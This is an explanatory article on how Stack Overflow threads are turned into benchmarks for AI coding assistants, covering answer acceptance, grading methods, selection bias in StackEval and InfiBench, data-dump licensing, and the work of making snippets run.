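# Forum questions as tests of AI coding help, and whether models get the resources human responders had

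## What a forum thread contains and how it becomes a test case

Programming forums are websites where people publicly ask and answer questions about code. The best known is Stack Overflow, which opened in 2008. By June 2023 its users had posted 23.54 million questions and 34.68 million answers, according to *InfiBench*, by Li, Geng and colleagues. Researchers use these questions to test large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. They give a model a question that a programmer once asked and check whether the reply would have solved the problem. A fixed set of such questions with a rule for grading the replies is called a benchmark.

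A thread is a forum question with its comments, edits and answers. The asker posts the question, and responders answer it. People write threads to help one another, so a thread rarely resembles an exam question, and a benchmark builder has to do a lot of work before a computer can grade replies to it.

### The parts of a thread

A thread opens with a title, which should attract someone able to help. On Meta Stack Exchange, where users of Stack Overflow and its sister sites discuss the rules, *A good title helps your question get the attention it deserves* gives "Problem with Java function" as an example of a title that is too vague. Real titles can be very specific. Among the questions from 2024 and 2025 in *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026), one title starts with the error message "API Error: 400 invalid beta flag" and then names the coding tool, cloud service and model the asker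 was using. Another reads "Python code to trim HTML content without losing html structure".

*DS-1000* (Lai, Li and colleagues, 2022) notes that the body of a question usually includes the asker's faulty code, an error message, or an example of the input they have and the output they want. *Beyond Code Snippets* (Alebachew, Vaishampayan and colleagues, 2026) quotes a typical question from someone trying to insert data into a Cassandra database from a Java web server. The post consists of a sentence of explanation, the code, the error, and a request for an opinion on what is wrong. To answer it, a responder needs to know about the Java code, the database settings and the web framework that connects them.

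Askers can also add links, screenshots and other files, called question resources. Responders often link to documentation or other pages, called answer resources. A model that receives only the text of the question may therefore have less to work with than the people who answered it.

Each question has between one and five tags, short labels such as "python" or "android" that the asker chooses. Benchmark builders use these tags to sort questions by programming language. Readers can comment on a question or an answer, and these comments contain some of the most useful corrections. *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a responder who used an obsolete programming interface and changed the answer after a commenter pointed this out within two minutes. Askers also edit their questions, often to add a detail that a commenter requested,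 so an archived thread may be clearer than the version the first responders saw.

A question can have any number of answers. Other users vote them up or down, and Stack Overflow by default sorts them by votes. Only the asker can mark one as accepted.

### What the accepted mark means

A green check mark identifies the accepted answer. Under the rules on Meta Stack Exchange, the asker can accept only one answer at a time and may move or remove the mark at any time. Askers may accept their own answer once the question is two days old. They are advised to choose the answer that was "the most helpful to you, personally".

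The mark is thus evidence only that one person was satisfied. Stack Overflow's *OK, Now Define "Answered"* (2008) describes acceptance as "a simple social convention" between the asker and the responder, and notes that some askers cannot recognise the best answer to their own question. Stack Overflow's staff also did not expect most askers to return to accept an answer, so a thread without an accepted answer may still contain a good one. Microsoft similarly defines the mark on its own question forum to mean that the answer solved the asker's problem, though it may be neither the best answer nor the final one.

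Stack Overflow showed the accepted answer above all others until September 2021, when it began to rank answers strictly by votes. On Meta Stack Exchange, some users argued that later visitors need the answer that most people found useful. Others replied that the asker has a reason to try the answer, while people who do not have the problem may vote for one that merely looks convincing. Neither acceptance nor a high vote count is a test of the code, and some benchmark builders require an answer to have both.

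The accepted mark also becomes less reliable with age, since an answer that worked when the asker accepted it can fail after the software changes. Zhang and colleagues searched for answers that a reader had described in a comment as deprecated, outdated or obsolete, and collected 52,177 of them. Of these, 44.1% were accepted answers. Only 30.7% of those accepted answers were edited after the comment, and the researchers found no case in which the asker had moved the mark to another answer. The keyword search also picked up answers that were not obsolete, which made up a quarter of a sample they checked by hand. Because the search covered only answers that readers had criticised, the share of all accepted answers that have gone out of date remains unknown.

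Benchmark builders use the accepted-answer mark anyway. Alebachew and colleagues call it a practical proxy for correctness and state that they did not verify the answers themselves. The reference answer, which a builder treats as correct when grading, is usually the accepted answer or an edited version of it, so any fault in the accepted answer can become a fault in the test.

### Two ways of grading a reply

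If the question calls for code, the builder can test the model's code by running it. A test case consists of an input and a check on the output. For a question about reversing a list, the input might be 3, 1, 2, and the check would be whether the program returns 2, 1, 3. No person has to read the code, and the same check works for every model.

*Benchmarks and Metrics for Evaluations of Code Generation* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2024) describes two ways to turn such checks into a score. The strict score is the percentage of tasks for which the model's program passes every test case. The average pass rate is the fraction of test cases each program passes, averaged over all tasks. If a model writes programs for ten tasks with three test cases each, and every program passes two of the three, the strict score is 0% and the average pass rate is 67%. Under either method, a pass shows only that the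 program worked on the inputs the builder thought to test.

Many forum questions ask for an explanation rather than a program, such as why an error occurs or how a language feature works. For these, test builders often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answer. *StackEval* (Shah, Genc and Araci, 2024) gave the judge the question, the accepted answer as a reference, the reply to be graded, and instructions to reason step by step before scoring. The scale runs from 0, for a wrong or irrelevant reply, to 3, for an accurate and detailed one. A score of 2 or 3 counts as acceptable, meaning that the asker could stop searching after reading the reply.

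The reference answer gives the judge something to compare against. Stack Overflow's 2025 article *Who watches the watchers?* notes that language models acting as judges tend to prefer longer answers and to pick whichever answer comes first. A reference reduces the room for such errors, but it also ties the grade to one responder's solution, which is a drawback when that solution is outdated or several good ones exist.

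### From thread to test, step by step

Builders generally follow these steps, though the details vary and some builders skip or reorder steps. Each step involves a decision that affects what the final score measures.

1. Collect the threads. The builder decides which forums and which years to draw on. Shah and colleagues used Stack Overflow and sister sites such as Ask Ubuntu, and took questions from January 2018 to September 2023.
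2. Select the threads to keep. The builder decides what counts as a good question and whether anyone could grade a reply to it. Li and colleagues started with all 23.54 million questions and ended with 234.
3. Reword the question, or leave it alone. Lai and colleagues rewrote vague questions until a test could settle them. Li and colleagues had experts cut long posts down to short instructions, because people write to chatbots more curtly than they write to forums. Alebachew and colleagues kept the askers' own words, since a language model that rewrites a question may slip knowledge of the solution into it.
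4. Make the code run. The builder decides which versions of the software to install, and supplies whatever data or definitions the asker left out.
5. Fix the reference answer. Shah and colleagues took the accepted answer. Lai and colleagues drew on several highly voted answers and repaired errors where they found them.
6. Write the grading rule. This may be a set of test cases, instructions for an LLM judge, or a simpler check, such as whether the reply contains a certain keyword.
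7. Decide what the model sees. Shah and colleagues dropped every thread with an image or a link. Lai and colleagues kept questions about charts but replaced the example pictures with code and text, because the models of the time could not read images.
8. Decide whether to alter the problem. A model may have seen the thread in training, so Lai and colleagues changed more than half of their problems, for instance by asking for the smallest value where the original asker wanted the largest.
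9. Review the result and discard what fails. Lai and colleagues had at least three experts check each problem, and five of them spent about 1,200 hours on the whole benchmark. Li and colleagues ran more than 30 models on a draft of 270 questions, removed those with faulty grading rules, and then dropped three languages that had too few questions left.

One of the 234 questions in InfiBench came from a forum user who wanted to style only the direct children of a page section with Tailwind CSS, a toolkit for styling web pages. The most popular answer, with 289 votes, used a notation available in version 3.1 of the toolkit. An expert reworded the question and graded responses by whether they contained that notation. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, replied that Tailwind had no direct way to do this and offered a workaround, so it received no points. The rule is clear and easy to apply, but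 it doesn't show whether the code around the notation works.

### Why evaluators want real threads

The usual alternative to forum questions is a set of puzzles. HumanEval, for years the most widely used coding benchmark, consists of 164 Python problems that experts wrote by hand. Each describes a single function, in 23 words on average, and includes everything needed to write it. These problems are easy to grade, but programmers seldom meet them in that form. Problems in DS-1000, which Lai and colleagues built from Stack Overflow, average 140 words and may include broken code, a table of data, and a goal the asker shows only through an example.

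Threads also include kinds of questions that puzzles leave out. In InfiBench, only 30% of the questions ask for code to be written or completed, while 27% ask for knowledge, 27% ask for help with a bug, and 16% concern configuration, such as getting a tool to run on a particular machine. A model that is very good at puzzles could still be poor at explaining why an installation fails.

Some of this realism is lost when threads become benchmark problems. More than half of the Stack Overflow questions that Lai and colleagues filtered out were removed because they asked for an explanation or general content, which test cases cannot grade. Rewording also removes some of the untidiness, since the model no longer has to notice a missing detail once an expert has filled it in.

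Stack Overflow is also a skewed sample of programmers' problems. Shah and colleagues point out that its moderators often remove subjective or exploratory questions, its users prefer short practical answers, and popular technologies attract more and better answers than obscure ones. A benchmark drawn from the site inherits these biases, so it represents everyday questions about common tools better than open-ended design work.

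CoNaLa (2018) took short Python tasks from Stack Overflow and graded replies by how closely their text matched a reference, which can penalise correct code for looking different. DS-1000 (2022) runs the code instead. Its 1,000 problems came from 451 threads about seven Python libraries, and the best public model of the time solved 43.3% of them. InfiBench (2024) covers 15 languages and includes questions without a runnable answer, and GPT-4 scored 70.64% on it. StackEval, also from 2024, has 925 questions in 25 languages and uses an LLM judge. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 95.5% on it, but only 83.0% on StackUnseen, a companion set of newer questions. Stack Overflow wrote in 2025 that a given model's scores on StackUnseen fell by about 12 to 14% a year as new questions came in. StackRepoQA, a 2026 benchmark by Alebachew and colleagues, links 1,318 questions to 134 open-source Java projects so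 that a model can search the project's code before it answers. The two models they tested, both from 2024, scored about 58% without searching the code and about 64% with the best search method.

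## Choosing which threads to keep

Benchmark builders need a copy of Stack Overflow's threads before they can choose among them. Stack Exchange, the company behind Stack Overflow and its sister sites, still gives copies away, but since 2024 it has attached conditions that are aimed at AI companies and also affect benchmark builders.

### Where the threads come from

The usual source is the data dump, a set of files containing the public posts of each site. Stack Exchange publishes a new dump every quarter. Users download it from their account settings, one site at a time, after ticking a box saying they do not intend to train a language model on the file. The company also offers the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, where anyone can run database queries on the posts, and a programming interface (API) through which programs can request posts.

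Until April 2024, Stack Exchange published its data dumps on the Internet Archive, and people could use them largely without restriction, according to heise's *Stack Exchange restricts data access for generative AI and the rest of the world*. In July 2024 the company stopped this and moved the dumps behind a login. One reason, according to a staff member's announcement quoted in *Stack Overflow Changes Data Dump Process* (2024), was to put "commercial pressure on LLM manufacturers" to give something back. The company had announced partnerships with Google and OpenAI earlier that year.

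The company has also restricted automated collection from its websites. It now admits only verified crawlers, according to a notice on Meta Stack Exchange, and limits how fast scripts can send requests without using the API. Its acceptable use policy forbids scraping for any use that breaks the site's terms or the content licence, unless the company has agreed in writing. Stack Exchange also announced that from June 2026 programs could no longer pass their API keys in the web address of a request, so old collection scripts may need repair.

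The dumps now also need some checking. *Fabricated data in Posts.xml for multiple/all data dumps* (2025) records that in August 2025 users found two nonsense posts in the files of several sites. One commenter guessed that they were bait to show which AI companies had trained on the data. Volunteers who re-upload the dumps to the Internet Archive wrote in the notes to Stack Exchange Community's *Stack Exchange Data Dump 2025-12-31* (2025) that the planted material began with the June 2025 release and that they had found none in the December one. Two posts among millions hardly matter if a benchmark's builders read every question, but a fully automatic pipeline could let one through.

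### What the licence means for publishing a benchmark

Everything users post on the network carries the Creative Commons licence CC BY-SA, which lets anyone copy and adapt a post, even commercially, if they credit the author and release any adaptation under the same licence. Posts contributed before 8 April 2011 are under version 2.5, those from then until 1 May 2018 are under 3.0, and those since are under 4.0, according to the notes to *Stack Exchange data dump*, another community copy. A benchmark with questions from January 2018 onwards, such as StackEval, therefore mixes two versions. A single thread can also mix them, for example if the question was posted in April 2018 and an answer in June.

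A builder who publishes threads should keep the link, the author's name and the licence version with each post. In *Attribution Required* (2009), Stack Overflow asked anyone republishing its content to show visibly where it came from. The share-alike condition also covers reworded questions, since rewording is a form of adaptation. Li and colleagues had experts rewrite the questions in InfiBench and released the benchmark under CC BY-SA 4.0.

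The tick box is harder to interpret. At first it required users to promise non-commercial use and agree not to pass the file on without permission. Within weeks the company narrowed the wording to say the file is for the user's own use and for "projects that do not include training a large language model". Stack Overflow may refuse future downloads to users who distribute the data for such training. Many users objected that CC BY-SA forbids added restrictions, which would make the promise unenforceable against people who merely reuse the posts.

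The wording does not stop anyone from building a benchmark, because testing a model is not training it. Once the benchmark is published, though, an AI company could train on its threads. People who convert the dumps to other formats and share them had a similar worry, and a staff member replied in *Timeline for Announcing a change to the data-dump process* that the company would not refuse someone the dumps because of what a downstream user might do. Stack Overflow's *Ongoing community data protection* (2024) adds that academic institutions using the data for research should not face restrictions. An academic benchmark therefore looks safe. The case is less clear for a company that uses a private benchmark to steer the training of its own model, because the test could be hard to separate from a project that includes training.

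Some builders might prefer to publish only thread numbers and let each user fetch the text. That avoids republishing the posts, but every user then needs access to the site, and Stack Exchange can, without notice, cut off anyone who breaks its API terms. Askers can also edit their posts, so two teams running the same benchmark a year apart might test their models on different versions of the same questions.

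### StackEval's rules

Shah and colleagues built StackEval at Prosus, the company that owns Stack Overflow, using data that colleagues at Stack Overflow provided. They list their selection rules clearly, but they do not report how many threads each rule removed and did not score models on the rejected threads, so each rule's effect on scores has to be inferred. They report that accuracy fell as questions became more complex and niche, and Stack Overflow found that models did worse on tags with fewer answers. A rule that removes hard or obscure questions should therefore raise scores.

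Each question needed at least one upvote. This removes posts such as vague questions, questions missing crucial code, and clear questions about tools so rare that few people with the same problem ever found the post. The rule probably raises scores, since models would probably do badly on these questions. They would have to guess what a vague question meant, and they would have little training data on rare tools.

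Each question also needed an accepted answer with at least one upvote. This removes every question that nobody solved, which probably includes some of the hardest on the site, and every question whose asker never returned to accept an answer. Removing the unsolved questions should raise scores, while the abandoned ones may be no harder than average. Requiring an upvote also filters out some wrong accepted answers, which can make a model lose marks for a correct reply. This raises scores too, but it also makes them more accurate.

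Shah and colleagues dropped any question-answer pair that contained an image or a link, because these complicate text-based processing. Even a plain-text question was dropped if its accepted answer linked to the documentation. The rule probably removed many questions about page layout, charts and error windows, where people would naturally include a screenshot. Most of the remaining questions can be solved from the text alone, which favours a model that sees only text. The rule also disadvantages models to some extent, because answers that link to official documentation often concern well-documented features, which models tend to know well.

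The limit of 16,000 characters removes threads with long logs or many files of code. Shah and colleagues applied it to the question and answer together, although Stack Overflow's account of the work describes it as a limit on answers. It probably removed few threads. At roughly four characters per token (the chunks of text that models process), 16,000 characters is 4,000 tokens, and three quarters of InfiBench's questions are under 360 tokens, though experts had shortened those. The threads it did remove would have been demanding, so the limit raises scores only slightly, if at all.

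Shah and colleagues then used the tags to identify each question's programming language, and sampled each language according to its popularity in Stack Overflow's 2023 survey of developers. Sampling by language leaves little room for questions that belong to no language, such as how to configure a server or undo a mistake in a version control tool. Such questions were presumably common in the source data, which included Stack Overflow's sister sites Server Fault, about running servers, and Ask Ubuntu, about the Ubuntu operating system. Popular languages also have the most training text, so this weighting should produce higher scores than sampling every language equally.

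The survey records which languages people use, which may differ from the languages they need help with. It also goes out of date quickly, and Stack Overflow (2026) has since published an edition with 30,903 responses. Less popular languages also have small samples. The 925 questions cover 25 languages, an average of 37 each, and weighting by popularity puts many languages well below that. If a language has ten questions, a single reply changes its score by ten percentage points.

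The questions date from January 2018 to September 2023. Leaving out earlier years lowers scores, because it removes many famous beginner questions that thousands of web pages have copied and that models answer easily. The 2023 cutoff raises scores by removing questions about software released after a model's training, though the companion benchmark, StackUnseen, covers later questions. The window also includes some months in which people could post a chatbot's reply as an answer. Stack Overflow banned content made with ChatGPT at the end of 2022, so the reference answers from 2023 should be human work if moderators caught violations.

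GPT-4 Turbo then labelled each question by type and by difficulty (beginner, intermediate or advanced). Shah and colleagues did not use these labels to choose questions, so the labels cannot change the overall score, but they do affect any claim about what models are good at. GPT-4 Turbo was also one of the models under test, and the paper includes no check of its labels against human ones. Some labels look debatable. In the paper's example of a conceptual question, someone wants to read a value inside a JavaScript object without knowing the object's key, which most programmers would call a request for working code. The types may not matter much in practice, because models that did well on one type also did well on the others, with correlations between 0.91 and 1.00.

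Finally, people reviewed the questions by hand for clarity, relevance to real-world coding and technical accuracy. Shah and colleagues do not say how many questions failed. Removing unclear questions raises scores by making the test easier, and removing wrong answers raises them by making it fairer. The remaining questions are not all fully specified. One comes from someone whose web application broke on a Debian server after an upgrade that had worked on their Windows machine. The post includes the error message and the failing line of code, but a responder still has to work out what differs between the two machines.

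Nearly all of these rules push scores up, so o1-preview's 95.5% on StackEval is probably higher than it would be on a random sample of programmers' questions. It is hard to find out how much higher. Scoring models on the rejected threads would be the obvious test, but many of those threads have no accepted answer, which StackEval's grading requires.

### How the site's habits add to the selection

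Shah and colleagues' filter also interacts with the biases they acknowledge in Stack Overflow: strict moderation, short answers and a tilt towards popular technologies.

Once moderators close a question, it has little chance of gaining an accepted answer. This may affect many beginners' questions. *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet Huxiu, reports that Stack Overflow closed or marked down nearly half of new users' questions after moderation tightened in 2014. Beginners are among the people most likely to ask an AI model for help, and they often phrase questions badly, so StackEval may be a weak test of how well models handle their questions.

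Shah and colleagues note that voting strengthens the bias towards popular technologies, because a question about a widely used tool has more readers who might upvote it. Requiring upvotes on both the question and the answer applies that advantage twice. The preference for short answers affects grading more than selection. When the reference answer is three lines of code, an LLM judge has little basis for grading a reply that explains why the error happened. Shah and colleagues warn that their benchmark may not capture a model's abilities across all programming paradigms or on theoretical matters, and advise using other methods alongside it.

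### How InfiBench's selection differs

Li and colleagues relied more on experts and reported how many questions remained at each stage. From 23.54 million questions, they kept those with an accepted answer and at least three positively voted answers. That left 1,090,238, or 4.6%. Keeping only questions with many views for their age reduced the pool to 17,402. They then removed questions whose language or subject they could not identify from common tags, along with questions about six languages, such as JSON and SQL, that only describe data or serve a narrow purpose. This left 13,854.

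At that point they stopped following the site's proportions and set a quota for each subject area, based on a study of what developers in their own organisation needed. They also gave every language at least about ten questions. Five in-house experts, one for each area, then picked from a random pool about twice the size of the quota. The table shows how much the resulting benchmark differs from the pool of 13,854.

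| Area | Share of the 13,854 questions | Planned share | Share of the final 234 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-end (what runs in the browser) | 40.4% | 25% | 26.9% |
| Back-end (what runs on the server) | 18.7% | 25% | 32.9% |
| Data science and machine learning | 21.4% | 25% | 23.9% |
| Mobile and desktop | 18.1% | 15% | 8.1% |
| IT operations | 1.4% | 10% | 8.1% |

The minimum per language strongly affected the selection. The pool contained 4,912 JavaScript questions, of which 44 reached the final benchmark, and 71 Ruby questions, of which 10 did. A Ruby question was therefore about 16 times as likely to be included. This represents less popular languages more fairly than StackEval does, but the overall score no longer reflects what people ask on the site. The share of mobile and desktop questions fell mainly because Li and colleagues dropped Kotlin, Swift and VBA.

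The table is the closest thing to a published measurement of selection bias in either benchmark. However, it compares the final set with a pool that had already lost more than 99.9% of the original questions, and it covers subject areas rather than difficulty. The heaviest cuts came from requiring several good answers and many views. Those rules favour common problems with known solutions even more strongly than StackEval's do, so they probably raise scores. The experts introduced another bias, since one person's idea of a high-quality question shaped each area.

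### The shrinking supply of new threads

All these rules need a large supply of threads. Huxiu reports that programmers posted 1,304 new questions on Stack Overflow in July 2026, compared with 207,000 in March 2014. If Li and colleagues' first rule kept 4.6% of them, a month's questions would yield about 60 usable threads across all languages. The real figure would probably be lower, because new questions have had less time than older ones to gather answers and votes. Some new content may also come from AI coding agents. In June 2026 Stack Overflow opened a public beta of a service where agents can look up solutions and add their own, according to Tech Times' *Stack Overflow for Agents Enters Beta* (2026). Builders who want recent questions from people will have to loosen their rules, wait longer between releases or look to other forums. Those who keep strict rules will mostly be choosing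 from old threads that models have had years to train on.

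## Making the code in a thread run

A benchmark builder who grades with test cases needs a working program, but most code in threads doesn't run as posted. Askers and responders write for readers who know the tools, and they often post only the few lines that matter.

### What people leave out

The smallest omission is the import, the line that loads a library. Python programmers usually load the data library pandas as pd, and a snippet that uses pd without this line stops with a "name not defined" error. Even with an import line, readers may not know what to install, because a library's import name can differ from its package name. For example, a program that imports sklearn needs the package scikit-learn. According to *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports* (2025), models answering Stack Overflow questions often left the reader to work out which library to install, and only a few,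 such as DeepSeek V3, gave installation instructions. A test builder therefore has to install the libraries that models are likely to use as well as those in the reference answer, or a correct reply may fail.

Other gaps are harder to fill. *Reproducibility of Issues Reported in Stack Overflow Questions* (Mondal and Roy, 2024) gives several examples from Java questions. One asker's test loaded an XML file on its first run but could not find it on the second and third. Nobody could recreate the problem without the file and its location. Another asker complained that their method for restarting a game kept some values from the previous round, but did not post the code for the game itself. A reader could write a stand-in to make the method run, but it would not reproduce the fault, which presumably lay in the missing code. A third post, about playing sounds, relied on audio classes that are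 incompatible with Java 8, the version the researchers used.

Mondal and Roy asked 53 Stack Overflow users to reproduce the problems in four questions and then assess a list of seven obstacles to reproducing them. Between 80% and 94% agreed with the obstacles. The users rated code with an important part missing as the most damaging.

### How many snippets run

Yang, Hussain and Lopes (2016) made the largest count in *From Query to Usable Code*, extracting about 3 million snippets from accepted answers in a 2014 data dump. They ran the Python and JavaScript snippets and tried to compile the Java and C# ones, that is, to translate them into a form the computer can run. Hossain, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2019), in *Executability of Python Snippets in Stack Overflow*, later tested Python answers in Python 2 and Python 3, with a ten-second limit per snippet. They installed the 40 most popular libraries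 in advance, and their software tried to install any others a snippet needed. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AgentExecutor*, quote a figure from the paper on an earlier tool, Treefix, for a small set of unmodified Python answers.

| Researchers | Language | Snippets | Share that ran or compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Python | 527,774 | 25.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | JavaScript | 816,227 | 20.0% |
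| Yang and colleagues | Java | 914,974 | 1.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | C# | 810,829 | 0.1% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Python | 269,784 | 27.9% |
| Chen and colleagues, quoting the Treefix paper | Python | 462 | 30% |

We can infer little about the quality of the answers from the gap between languages. Java and C# code normally has to be inside a class, which people leave out of short examples, while Python can run a single line on its own. Yang and colleagues also counted everything users had formatted as code, including single words. Removing the single words raised the share of Java snippets that compiled to only 1.6%.

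The Python figures have stayed close to one another, but they can count faulty code as runnable, because a snippet that defines a function and never calls it will run without an error even if the function is wrong. One of the JavaScript snippets that Yang and colleagues counted as runnable only defines a function for changing a colour.

The reasons code fails depend heavily on the setup. Hossain and colleagues found that about 30% of snippets failed in Python 2 because of a syntax error and 29% because of an undefined name, while only 1.3% failed on an import. Horton and Parnin (2018), in *Gistable*, ran Python files that people had shared on GitHub, and 52.4% of them failed on an import. They used a default Python installation, whereas Hossain and colleagues installed libraries as they went along. Hossain and colleagues also kept only questions whose sole tag was "python", which excluded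 any also tagged with a data library such as numpy. Library problems are therefore likely to be more common in data science questions than their figures suggest.

An answer's accepted mark doesn't help readers find runnable code. Hossain and colleagues found that the share of snippets that ran differed by less than two percentage points between accepted and other answers. They suggest that people usually value an explanation more than code that runs with little effort. Snippets reused in a GitHub project ran more often, at 35.1%.

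### Reproducing the asker's problem

When an asker reports a fault, the builder has to make the program go wrong in the way they described, which is harder than getting it to run. In one Java question, a program meant to read a person's full name printed only the first name. The program runs without an error message, so the builder has to check that the surname is missing from the output. If the asker reports an error message, the builder has succeeded only when the program fails with that message.

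For *The Reproducibility of Programming-Related Issues in Stack Overflow Questions* (Mondal, Rahman and colleagues, 2021), four developers spent 300 hours trying by hand to reproduce the problems described in 400 Java and 400 Python questions that contained code. When one developer failed, another tried. They reproduced 67.5% of the Java problems and failed on 21.8%; for Python, they reproduced 71% and failed on 18.5%. In most of the remaining questions, the asker's claim was wrong. For example, one asker reported that a program could not read some text, but it read the text correctly for the researchers and two commenters. The other questions were too vague to test, such as a complaint that clicking a button caused an error in a program with several buttons.

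Of the Python problems that the developers reproduced, 78% appeared without any change to the code, compared with 32% for Java. The Python figure is far higher than the 26 to 30% of Python answers that run, partly because code that fails with the reported error counts as a success here. Minor repairs, such as adding an import or a sample value from the question, took 15 to 30 minutes. Major ones, such as working out which library the asker had used, took 30 to 60 minutes.

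More than half of the Python problems that nobody could reproduce lacked an important part of the code, and about 22% depended on a database or file. For Java, the most common obstacle, in 51% of cases, was a class or method that the post used but did not define. Someone building a test can invent a file with plausible contents, but guessing at missing code is riskier because the guess may remove the bug or introduce a different one.

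InfiBench and StackEval both require a thread to have an accepted answer, which removes many of these questions and saves the builder a lot of repair work. In the samples, 69 of the 87 irreproducible Java questions and 55 of the 74 irreproducible Python questions had no accepted answer. If wrong claims and vague questions are set aside, keeping only questions with an accepted answer lowers the irreproducible share from 24% to 8% for Java and from 21% to 10% for Python.

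Mondal and Roy also trained a program to predict whether someone could reproduce a problem, using nine features of the code, including its length and whether it compiles. It was right 82.8% of the time, which might be good enough for sorting a large pool of questions before people read them.

### Code that has gone out of date

In the study by Hossain and colleagues, 19.6% of the snippets that ran in Python 2 did not run in Python 3. A well-known cause is the print command, which needs brackets in Python 3. When a snippet fails, a test builder should try an older version of Python before discarding the thread.

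Choosing recent threads only partly solves the problem. Zhang and colleagues studied obsolete answers, using comments posted up to 2017, and found that 58.4% drew a comment about obsolescence within 24 hours. Those answers were probably already out of date when posted. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, people had updated only 20.5% of the obsolete answers. Comments about other faults often have no effect either. *Towards Better Answers* (2024) cites a finding that people edit only 4.6% of answers after a comment, and describes a popular answer whose problematic code stayed in place for more than eight years. A builder should therefore read the comments before using an accepted answer as the reference.

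Zhang and colleagues distinguish answers that no longer work from legacy answers, which still work but have a better replacement. Some legacy answers work only with older software, such as one for versions of the web framework Rails before 3.0.0. If the builder installs the old version, the reference answer will run, but a model that replies with the current method may fail because that method may not exist in the old version. With the latest version, the reference answer may fail instead. If the asker named a version, the builder can install it and include it in the question. Otherwise the builder has to pick a version and tell the model, which gives the model a detail that the original responders had to guess.

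### Inventing the missing context

Language models can now fill many of these gaps automatically. Chen and colleagues built AgentExecutor, which sets up a separate environment for each snippet, installs libraries, creates missing files and adds code before the snippet. It then runs the result and uses any error messages to try again. This raised the share of the 462 Stack Overflow snippets that ran in full from 30% to 91%. The average snippet took about two and a half minutes and cost 2.3 cents.

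A snippet counts as fully run if every line worked under at least one of the invented setups. For example, one snippet removes a trailing slash from a web path and stores the result in an object, but defines neither the path nor the object. Every line runs when a setup supplies the path "/static/" and an empty object. This is enough for the software analysis that Chen and colleagues have in mind. However, AgentExecutor does not check whether the invented values resemble the asker's. A benchmark builder also needs to know this, since a fault may appear only with particular data.

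### How Reprodgen rebuilds a thread

*From Discussion to Execution* (Ayon, Wardat and Ahmed, 2026) describes Reprodgen, which uses language models to turn a thread about a Python data library into two complete programs. The goal is code that runs and stays faithful to the thread, so the faulty program shows the asker's problem and the fixed one applies the responder's solution.

In one of its threads, someone wanted to count how often each word occurred in a pandas table of about 12 million rows. They used `df.groupby('word').count()`, which groups the rows by word and counts each group, but it was slow. The accepted answer recommends `df['word'].value_counts()`, which counts the words directly. The post includes no sample data, list of libraries or complete program. Reprodgen handles such a thread as follows.

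1. Parse the post. The software fetches the question and its answers and selects the accepted answer. If there is none, it takes the highest-rated one, and a person decides unclear cases.
2. Write notes on the thread. A generator model states what the code is for, lists its requirements and sets out its logic step by step. It does this separately for the faulty and fixed programs. For the pandas thread, the notes on the faulty program should keep the slow method.
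3. Check the notes. A second model, the reviewer, labels them correct, partially correct, incorrect or unknown and gives its reasons. The generator uses these comments to revise them.
4. Write the programs. The generator produces each program with invented data and a list of the libraries it thinks the program needs. In the pandas example, it also fixes the random seed, a starting number that makes the invented data come out the same every time.
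5. Run them. The software installs the listed libraries in a container, an isolated environment with its own software, and runs each program. It records the printed output, any error messages and the exit code, a number that shows whether the program ended normally.
6. Feed errors back. If a program fails, the generator sees the error and tries again, for up to three rounds. Ayon and colleagues chose this limit after a trial on 20 programs, in which further rounds rarely helped.
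7. Check faithfulness. The reviewer compares the code and its output with the thread and judges whether the program shows the described fault or fix. Its comments can lead to up to three more rounds of revision.

Ayon and colleagues also gave the pandas thread to two existing tools. AutoCodeRover, which repairs code in complete software projects, replaced the slow method with the fast one but supplied no data or imports, so its code could not run. ArchCode, which writes code from a description of requirements, wrongly treated the request for a better method as an instruction and produced the fast version when the researchers wanted the slow one.

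### Why running is not enough

Suppose the invented table has six rows, with the words "the", "cat", "the", "dog", "the" and "cat" in one column and the numbers of the documents they came from in another. The faulty program groups the rows and prints `cat 2`, `dog 1`, `the 3`, in alphabetical order. The fixed program prints `the 3`, `cat 2`, `dog 1`, because, according to the pandas documentation, `value_counts` puts the most frequent value first.

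Both programs run to the end and produce the same counts, so neither result can be used to identify the fix. They print the words in different orders, but the asker did not complain about that, so a test that compared the printed text would separate the programs for the wrong reason. Such a test could also be unreliable if two words were equally common, because pandas did not guarantee a consistent order for ties before version 3.0.0.

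The asker complained about speed, but with six rows both programs finish almost at once. To show the problem, the builder has to generate a table with millions of rows and time the two methods. Requiring value_counts to be clearly faster on the same machine is safer than setting a limit in seconds, because a fast computer might run even the slow method within the limit.

Ayon and colleagues use two measures that reflect this difference. The execution rate (ER) is the share of programs that run to the end without an error, whether or not the output is right. If E programs out of N run, then

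ER = E / N

The success rate (SR) is the share that a judge considers correct. For each thread i, the judge compares the generated program Cᵢ with the behaviour it should show, Bᵢ:

SR = (1 / N) × Σᵢ 1[Judge(Cᵢ, Bᵢ) = correct]

The bracketed term counts as 1 when the judge's verdict is "correct" and 0 otherwise. If seven of ten programs run and the judge accepts five, the execution rate is 70% and the success rate is 50%. In the pandas example, a "fixed" program that still used the slow method would count towards the execution rate but should not count towards the success rate.

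Reprodgen's own results show that more programs can run while the judge accepts fewer of them. Ayon and colleagues used Google's open model Gemma 3 to recreate faults from 50 GitHub issues, which are problem reports that users file with a software project. Without the notes from step 2, 35 of the faulty programs ran and the judge accepted 34. With the notes, 48 ran and the judge accepted 31.

### How the threads became a benchmark

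Ayon and colleagues requested the top 500 Stack Overflow posts for each of seven tags, including numpy, pandas and matplotlib, and obtained 3,482 usable posts. They removed posts that lacked an accepted answer or code, along with posts about crashes, leaving 2,005. A language model then picked out 578 that seemed to describe a fault. After removing duplicates and 100 cases that were unsuitable or too easy, two annotators agreed on 427.

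This benchmark removes crashes, so a high execution rate makes sense even for its faulty programs. A program that reproduced a crash would lower the rate, but the remaining faults are wrong results and slow code, and programs with those faults should run normally. Crashes are also among the easiest faults to test automatically, so testing the rest relies more heavily on someone's judgement.

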